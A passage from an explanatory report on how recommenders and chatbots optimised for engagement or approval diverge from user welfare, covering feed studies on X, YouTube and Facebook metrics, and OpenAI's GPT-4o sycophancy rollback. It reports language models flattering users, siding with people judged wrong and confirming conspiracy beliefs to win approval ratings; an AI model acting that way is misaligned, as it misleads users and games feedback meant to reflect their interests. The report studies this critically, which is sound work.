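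## Surveys and experiments on what users reward and what they value

A live test can show that people clicked more, but not whether they were glad they did, so some researchers ask users and compare the answers with their behaviour. Economists call what people say they want a stated preference, and what their behaviour suggests they want a revealed preference. If the two differ, a model trained on behaviour may be giving people what they respond to at the expense of what they value. That conclusion holds only if survey answers are the better guide to what people value, which is open to dispute.

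### Twitter's engagement ranking

For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter, now X, in February 2023. Twitter's ranker predicted several kinds of engagement, such as retweets, replies and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. The 806 US participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts from their engagement-ranked timeline. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and reported, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter, what emotions the author expressed and how the post made them feel.

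The table shows how the engagement-ranked posts differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Users slightly preferred the engagement-ranked posts overall, but among political posts they slightly preferred the chronological ones. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random engagement-ranked post would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52 per cent of the time overall and about 45 per cent of the time among political posts. The effect on anger was much larger. The engagement timeline also contained more hostility towards people on the other political side (+0.24). Reading it made people feel worse about their political opponents (−0.17) but slightly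 happier on average (+0.12).

Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement timeline. But users did not want the political posts the ranker selected, and measuring time spent would not have revealed this. Time spent was a roughly accurate guide to the rest of the feed, where users' answers mildly supported engagement ranking.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on stated preference. For each person, they scored roughly 20 posts 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. The resulting timeline was less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than the engagement timeline, but it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping posts from the reader's opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. When the researchers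 broke ties in favour of less hostile posts, instead of at random, hostility fell sharply without favouring the reader's own side in this way. The simulation had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so it can't show what a platform could do with all its posts.

The audit compared the timeline Twitter's full system produced with one sorted by time, not relevance. It therefore can't show how the model would have ranked posts if engineers had trained it on relevance, or how much of the anger came from the training target rather than the rest of the system.

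### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) changed the whole feed and followed users for longer. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, they randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.25. The switch had no significant effect on wellbeing in either direction, though wellbeing is a blunt measure here because a feed is a small part of most people's lives.

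The algorithm did change whom people followed. Of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7 per cent followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People tended to keep following such accounts after turning the algorithm off. The Twitter audit may therefore understate the algorithm's total effect, because a chronological timeline includes accounts that users found through the algorithm.

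In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour up or down in X users' feeds, and otherwise left X's ranking in place. The ten-day experiment included a week of altered feeds, and 1,256 people completed it. In short surveys within the feed, those who saw fewer such posts reported 5.1 points less anger and 3.7 points less sadness, on scales from 0 to 100. They also felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale. The researchers found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, although The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that these people spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts.

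In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a much larger experiment, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankers on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. The rankers promoted material such as credible news, or posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, they reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. But users reported slightly worse experiences on social media, with an index of those experiences falling by 0.038 standard deviations. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X.

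Two rankers accounted for most of that decline, one that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that unpleasant news, or the loss of posts from familiar accounts, may explain it. The effect is tiny, but it counts against assuming that less engagement-driven content must be better for users. Reducing political hostility may benefit society even when users enjoy their feeds less, but that is separate from the benefit to users themselves.

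### Advice that takes the user's side

With chatbots, the main concern is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common sycophancy was in 11 language models. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases on average.

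Three experiments tested how such answers affect people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot. All participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after approving replies.

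| Question | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was I in the right? | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Am I willing to apologise or make changes? | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| How good was the reply? | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would I use this adviser again? | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who received approval rated the reply more highly and were keener to return, but were less willing to repair the relationship. The effects on judgement were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had read disapproving replies, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read approving ones. A letter is closer to behaviour than a rating is, though writing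 one for an experiment is much easier than apologising in person.

Users may not notice the flattery. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to their girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. The model described this as "unconventional" but apparently motivated by a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Participants in the experiments often described the approving chatbot as objective or honest, and if they couldn't tell it was taking their side, they couldn't rate it lower for that.

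An important weakness of the comparison is that it had no neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues explained in a 2025 version of the paper that both chatbots in the live experiment were GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They didn't include a neutral chatbot partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The gap of 1.03 points could therefore come from flattery raising people's opinion of themselves, from criticism lowering it, or from both. No one independently judged the real conflicts either. Some participants had probably behaved well and would have been right to give a poor rating to a chatbot that condemned them.

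Willingness to apologise is also an imperfect measure of user utility, because an apology may mainly benefit the other person. Cheng and colleagues didn't follow participants to see whether those who made peace were happier for it. The experiments provide good evidence that people reward approval and that approval changes their judgement, but weaker evidence that it leaves them worse off by their own standards.

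The experiments also can't show how any model became sycophantic in training. In the live chat, the approval came from written instructions. In the imagined disputes, the approving replies were GPT-4o's own, but the researchers didn't examine what in its training led to them. Cheng and colleagues think it likely that optimising for immediate satisfaction has already pushed models towards appeasement. Their results make the incentive for this clear, but confirming that it has changed models would require comparing them before and after such training.

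### Approval in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. This definition is unusually close to user utility because it uses the person's own standard for values and actions.

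A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, though, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Another Claude model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe". In severe cases, the chatbot confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy, told them their partners were narcissists, or wrote romantic messages that the users seemed to send unchanged. The model's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

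Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential distortion of the user's beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. An average across all conversations could therefore hide a problem concentrated in personal advice.

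Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 other conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This held for all three kinds and across subject areas.

Ratings differed when the transcript contained signs that harm had actually occurred. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave more approval than average, but those who had acted against their values, or adopted judgements that were not their own, gave much less. The second result is partly due to the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" about a message the chatbot had drafted. Still, the contrast shows that approval ratings can reflect harm that users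 regret but miss harm they don't recognise, such as coming to believe in a conspiracy.

These ratings are weaker evidence than the experiments because nobody assigned users to different answers. People seeking confirmation may rate more generously, and most users don't rate conversations. The researchers also had no ratings of what Claude might have said instead, so they can't tell whether the same person would have approved less of a more challenging answer.

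Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (their term for a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude produce up to 32 answers to each, and kept the answer that the preference model scored highest. Selecting from more answers didn't change the share of disempowering ones much, so the preference model neither reproduced nor corrected the bias in the thumbs data. The prompts were artificial, and selecting among finished answers changes behaviour less than training a model can.

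The share of rated conversations with disempowering potential rose during the year, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The rise was gradual, however, and the study can't establish whether it came from how those models were trained, from users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems, or from a different group of users leaving ratings.

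### Where warmth and agreement may help

In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, half of the chatbot's replies had a warm, informal tone and half a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or were willing to make amends, but both were affected by whether the reply approved of their actions. A chatbot could therefore tell someone kindly that they owe a friend an apology, and a company could train for warmth without necessarily training for approval.

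Agreement can also be deserved, and the right amount depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks for help editing a message may not want a verdict on the quarrel behind it. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a 2026 letter to *Science* by Shaoshuai Meng, raised questions about the study's interpretation. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*—Response, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors, assistants and neutral outsiders, often all at once. This weakens the claim that models agree too often in general, but it matters less for the Reddit posts, whose writers had explicitly asked whether they were in the wrong.

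Validation may also be valuable in itself. Cheng and colleagues cite research suggesting that people benefit from thinking well of themselves, so a higher rating for a flattering reply may reflect a real, if brief, pleasure. Support matters more in a crisis, and about one in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as abuse or suicidal thoughts. Sharma and colleagues argue that the chatbot should put these users' immediate safety ahead of encouraging them to reach their own conclusions. They also note that deferring to someone else is often harmless, as when a patient follows a doctor's advice.

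However, neither study measured whether using a warm or agreeable chatbot left people better off weeks later. The evidence of benefit is therefore indirect, as is much of the evidence of harm.

### Whether a survey answer is better evidence than a click

One objection to this evidence is that survey answers are only another proxy for what people value. Clicking, watching and returning take time, while claiming to prefer serious journalism takes no effort and makes a good impression. On this view, someone who says they want less outrage but keeps reading it has revealed their real taste. But behaviour can also misrepresent what people value, because some of it is impulsive, as in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues. Since either measure could be wrong, we should ask whether the known faults of surveys could explain the results.

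The most obvious problem with surveys is that people may give answers that make them look good. Participants in the Twitter audit saw posts from both timelines mixed together, so a general tendency to give respectable answers would largely have cancelled out, though a specific reluctance to admit to enjoying angry political posts would not have. But people who wanted to look fair-minded would presumably also have rejected attacks on their opponents, and the timeline built from their answers kept about as many of those as the engagement timeline did. Self-image is therefore unlikely to fully explain the answers, at least in that study.

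In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked young adults to design a news feed for a fictional person. The participants had said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources in a mock feed. The feeds they designed drew on more reliable sources than a feed built to maximise engagement, and the participants found their own feeds more satisfying. But the study had only 20 participants, whom the researchers chose because their words and behaviour differed. People may also be more high-minded when they choose for someone else.

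Surveys that rely on memory may also miss effects. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, participants reported less anger and sadness in surveys inside the feed, but a survey after the experiment, which asked about the previous week, found no significant difference. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the emotions probably didn't last, but people may also have forgotten them, or the later survey's five-point scale may have been too coarse to pick them up. Stray and colleagues asked users to recall the previous two weeks, so their small negative result may have the same weakness. Self-reports can still be reliable. When Gauthier and colleagues asked participants whether they had kept to their assigned feed, 85 per cent said they mostly or always had. Among the smaller group whose settings the researchers could check, 89 per cent were on their assigned feed.

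Answers also depend on how researchers ask. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared two ways of finding out what people wanted from a feed. When an interview drew out their preferences, 48 per cent preferred the resulting feed to a baseline and 29 per cent preferred the baseline. When people filled in a structured form instead, the split was 33 to 28 per cent, not a significant difference. A weak survey result may therefore mean that the questions were poor, not that people have no considered preferences. This matters for platforms that use survey answers as training targets, because a model will learn whatever the questions capture.

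The chatbot studies show that asking people isn't enough by itself. Thumbs-up and ratings of answer quality are both stated judgements, and both favoured conversations that may have misled the user. Whether a judgement is considered or impulsive probably depends more on what people know at the time and how long they have had to think than on whether they express it in words or clicks. Cheng and colleagues collected their ratings before telling participants that the chatbot's opinion had been fixed in advance. Asking the same people again after that disclosure, or a month later when they knew how the quarrel had turned out, would have come closer to measuring user utility.

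## Company records from YouTube, Facebook and OpenAI

Outside researchers can record what a ranker shows people, but they seldom learn why the company chose the ranker's target or what its staff knew about the results. Company statements, leaked documents, interviews with employees and court evidence can help answer both questions. All of these sources need some caution, because companies explain their own decisions favourably, and journalists and lawyers select the documents that support their story.

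### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favoured videos that attracted clicks. In the post *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube admitted that this had rewarded videos with suggestive thumbnails, even if people clicked and then left. It changed its suggestions in March 2012, and its search ranking in October, to favour videos that lengthened a viewer's session, including whatever they watched next. In October, YouTube said its experiments had resulted in "less clicking, more watching".

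YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found. The post also gave commercial reasons. People watched about 4 billion hours of YouTube a month, while the average household watched several hours of television a day, so the company saw plenty of room to grow. More viewing would also earn more money for video creators.

Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering, later gave a fuller account in a post for YouTube, *On YouTube's recommendation system*. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on several videos in a row that turned out to show fans talking in their bedrooms, and a system that counted clicks would treat every click as a success. When YouTube added watch time to the recommender, views immediately fell by 20 per cent. YouTube accepted the loss because it believed viewers were getting more value, though Goodrow gives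 no measurement of that value from the time.

### Predicting what viewers will say in a survey

Watch time also includes time that viewers don't find worthwhile, such as the late nights Goodrow spent on random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Few people answer, so YouTube trains a model to predict everyone else's ratings and keeps some real answers out of training to check the model's accuracy. According to Arab News, the engineers wanted to prevent the bad feeling that can follow hours of uninspired viewing.

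YouTube doesn't rely on satisfaction alone either. Goodrow points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat. For news and information, models trained on human evaluators' judgements can override the other signals. When YouTube demoted sensational tabloid material, watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months compared with not demoting it. If that comparison is sound, the recommender had been reducing watch time by promoting this material, though it was meant to increase it.

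A 2026 trial in Los Angeles produced evidence that the blog posts left out. A 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, had sued YouTube and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over harm she said their products had done her since childhood. *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that in 2013 YouTube set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, more than seven times the 2012 figure. *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (Channels TV, 2026) reports that Goodrow, a YouTube executive, told the jury that YouTube "is not designed to maximize time" and that endless scrolling would be a sign of failure.

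The target shows that YouTube wanted much more watch time as well as a better measure than clicks. It doesn't show that the extra hours were bad for viewers, since a service also gains hours when it has more users and better videos. Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company thought watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube was then developing another metric, "quality watch time", but had not settled how it would work.

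Outsiders can only infer how far YouTube has replaced engagement with satisfaction, because it offers no fixed formula. Search Engine Journal describes clicks and watch time as still important alongside surveys, and the Mozilla Foundation, which campaigns on internet policy, argues that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's well-being. YouTube also hasn't released a comparison of viewers' satisfaction before and after each change, so its record is clearer about why each proxy failed than about how much the next one helped.

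### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, changed his product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that interaction was better for well-being than passively watching videos, and predicted that time on Facebook and some measures of engagement would fall.

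Facebook had a second motive, according to internal documents reported by Hagey and Horwitz (2021) in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. Metz, reporting for CNN Business, dates the plan for a new metric to December 2017. The two motives are compatible, and one employee gave both in a training video, speaking of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and adding that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

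Facebook's new metric, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI, gave a like one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment or message 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points for how closely the people were connected. Before those adjustments, a post with 11 significant comments would outscore one with 300 likes, whether the commenters were offering congratulations or arguing.

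The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 found that time spent had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day had mostly improved. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse. This is some of the most direct evidence that a business metric and user utility moved in opposite directions, though Hagey and Horwitz give no figure for the decline in users' opinion of their feeds.

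Publishers and politicians also adapted. Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, so it had an interest in complaining, but Facebook's researchers heard similar accounts from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These accounts closely fit adversarial Goodhart, since people outside the company changed what they produced to suit its measure.

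### How Facebook revised the weights

Facebook's data scientists focused on a part of the formula known as "downstream MSI", which promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this part for civic and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending the change. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

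Facebook changed the weights of its emoji reactions sooner. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) uses internal documents to trace how many likes each reaction was worth.

| Period | "Angry" | "Love" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first change | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook had reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than clicking like and so signalled a stronger response. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed lower weights several times that year, but Facebook kept the existing ones, partly because it was reluctant to treat emotions differently. Later research found that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts.

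After Facebook cut the weight for anger to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. The company apparently lost nothing by removing a harmful signal. Other changes may have contributed to these results, however. Facebook raised the weights for "love" and "sad" in the same round, and it stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed.

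Merrill and Oremus also describe a fault that recalls the theory of heavy-tailed errors. The formula had no upper limit, so although an average post scored a few hundred points, a few scored as much as a billion. Facebook usually penalized a suspect post by halving its score. Half a billion points still put a post at the top of the feed, so the penalty failed on the posts that the formula had promoted most.

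Facebook defended the overall aim. According to a report carried by Canal Meio, spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had tested several versions before launch and kept updating the formula in response to research and users' feedback. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to deal with this. Another spokesperson denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, many of which are decades older than Facebook.

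The Cato Institute, a US think tank, objected to the focus on anger because all the emojis had the same weight and people used "love" far more. In 2020 users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so with equal weights "angry" contributed about a twenty-fifth as much as "love" to scores across the site. But this site-wide average is a poor guide to political and health posts, where Facebook's researchers found the angry reactions concentrated.

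The documents show that staff warned of harm and that executives weighed proposed remedies against engagement. The evidence that the 2018 change made Facebook angrier as a whole is weaker, consisting mostly of publishers' complaints and correlations between reactions and types of post. The tests that reduced downstream MSI are stronger evidence because Facebook changed part of the formula and measured the results, but they concerned false content on particular topics.

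### Engagement targets in recent court cases

Later court cases have produced more evidence about which metrics Meta's staff were trying to raise. In a 2015 email, Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing time spent by 12 per cent the following year, according to a press report quoted by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies. A 2016 email gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*.

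These emails are consistent with Zuckerberg's deposition, reported by Fortune (2026), in which he agreed that time spent had been a major engagement goal until some point in 2017 and said the company had since focused on other metrics. A newer document, described in Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), contains "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per person in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. These could be forecasts rather than targets, and Zuckerberg told the jury that time spent was a "proxy" for whether people found the product valuable. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more* that he assumes people use a thing more if it is useful to them. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, that assumption fails for moreish content.

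Facebook could drop its goal for time spent and still optimise for engagement, because its meaningful social interactions (MSI) metric is a weighted count of engagement. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist testifying in New Mexico, made this argument about Meta's use of the word "meaningful", as Hughes (2026) reports in *For Meta, 'meaningful' interactions linked to engagement, expert tells N.M. court*. In Tennessee, a Meta executive testified that Instagram does not optimise for time spent because its adverts would be less lucrative if it did, according to MLex (2026). Even if that is true, it rules out only time spent as a target, and the reason given is advertising revenue, which is also a business metric.

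The *Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Findings of Fact* (2025), filed in the US competition regulator's monopoly case against Meta, quotes an internal document that treats "engagement" and "Feed MSI" as equivalent. It also argues that user sentiment towards Facebook and Instagram, as measured by surveys, had declined for years, and that people wanted to see more of their friends. These are the FTC's proposed findings, not a court's. One result complicates the idea that engagement competes with what users want, because showing more posts from friends and family on Instagram increased both time spent and interaction in Meta's experiments. The FTC blames the decline in sentiment on weak competition, too little investment and more adverts, so the decline can't simply be attributed to the ranking target.

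The Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, YouTube's owner, liable and awarded KGM $6 million (Fortune, 2026). YouTube has appealed (Huamani, *YouTube appeals verdict, argues it isn't a social media platform*, 2026). In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states (Newsday, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The verdict and settlement don't measure the effect of a ranking target. The cases also concerned features such as endless feeds and autoplay, and both sides had produced evidence that family, genes and many other things shape mental health, according to findings published by the New Mexico Courts (2026).

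### OpenAI's combined reward signals

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, its chatbot. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more detailed and more tentative account.

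OpenAI trains its chatbot with several reward signals at once, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. In the simplest arrangement, the training score for an answer y is a weighted sum:

R(y) = w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y)

Each r is one signal's score, and each w is that signal's weight. OpenAI has not given its formula or weights, but it says that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shapes the finished model. A new signal can therefore change the model's behaviour even if the old signals are unchanged, because they now make up less of the total.

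The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, as experiments by Cheng and colleagues later confirmed. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

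An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose the primary signal puts a frank answer 1 point ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.4 points towards flattery. The KL formula given earlier, with a penalty strength of 0.5 and a reference model that flatters 20 per cent of the time, then gives these results:

| Changes included | Lead of the frank answer | Share of flattering answers |
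|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 3% |
| One | 0.6 | 7% |
| Two | 0.2 | 14% |
| Three | −0.2 | 27% |

A team testing any one change would see flattery rise from 3 to 7 per cent, which is easy to miss or to accept in return for other improvements. With all three changes together, flattery earns the higher reward.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and said only that the changes "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. It also published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, which would be needed to measure how much that signal contributed.

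### Why OpenAI's tests missed the problem

Before a launch, OpenAI ran offline tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding, as well as chat performance and personality. The update did well on these, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new model. It judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The A/B test therefore relied partly on the same kind of approval used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to pass.

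In the last check, expert staff spent time talking to the model, and some reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure at the company. Engineers had built many candidate updates, and one called HH stood out in A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH prolonged conversations and praised users too much.

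The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI attributed the problem to several changes acting together, while the reporters wrote that its staff found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Many of the interviewees spoke anonymously, and OpenAI had its reputation to protect, so neither account is clearly more reliable. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* takes OpenAI's admission that it had no launch test for sycophancy as a sign that the release was premature.

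### The rollback and what OpenAI measures now

Complaints began at once. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The size of the drift cannot be measured from this case, because the people who complained publicly were not a random sample and OpenAI did not say what share of users disliked HH or how much more sycophantic it was.

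OpenAI described the March version, to which it returned, as more balanced. But the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version. OpenAI kept that version because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some models early and pay more attention to expert testers. In its first statement, it had also promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not explain how it would measure this.

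In August 2025, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which was less inclined to validate users. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, OpenAI also added a warning about overuse. Some users found the new model cold. In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an attached memo set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

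OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. This argument is very close to Zuckerberg's defence of time spent and has the same weakness. In an earlier study that also surveyed more than 4,000 users, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't prove that use caused harm, but it does make frequent return an ambiguous sign of benefit.

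Users' attachment to a model is hard to interpret for the same reason. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, some users protested, although Fortune (2026) reports that only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day. The protesters may have valued the model's warmth even after thinking it over, or they may have been the people most affected by its flattery.

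### What case reports can establish

Records like these are good evidence of a failure and of how the company missed it. They include details that a published A/B test would normally leave out, such as the Facebook surveys and memos that pointed to trouble while the company's main metric improved, and the doubts of OpenAI's testers, which the company overruled.

These records can't show how common such failures are. OpenAI withdrew one of the five major GPT-4o updates it had released in about a year, but one in five may understate the failure rate, because Altman's remark implies that at least one other update had a similar fault and stayed in use. Outsiders also hear little about changes that went well, or about failures that caused no leak, lawsuit or public complaint.

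The records also can't isolate a single cause. Facebook changed its weights while publishers were changing their posts, and OpenAI combined several updates in one release. Both cases mainly concern user utility. Neither company published human relevance grades from before and after the change, so the records don't show whether relevance fell or by how much.

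## Production reports on models trained against predicted user behaviour

Engineers' own reports describe how a company trained its model, which leaked memos and court exhibits rarely do. Several reports from 2025 and 2026 also include live tests. Most of the systems they describe are trained against a reward model that predicts what people will prefer or do, and a live test can show whether those predictions were wrong.

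*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from Chai Research, whose app offers companion chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. For each message, the chatbot drafted several replies, and a small reward model trained on users' behaviour picked the one to send. The chatbot's own parameters stayed the same. In a thirty-day test on new users, Chai compared three of these reward models with the chatbot alone.

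| What the reward model predicted | Change in chat length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the chat | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened chats the most improved retention the least, so a company choosing by chat length would have picked the wrong model even for its own purposes.

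### How Meta trained its chat characters

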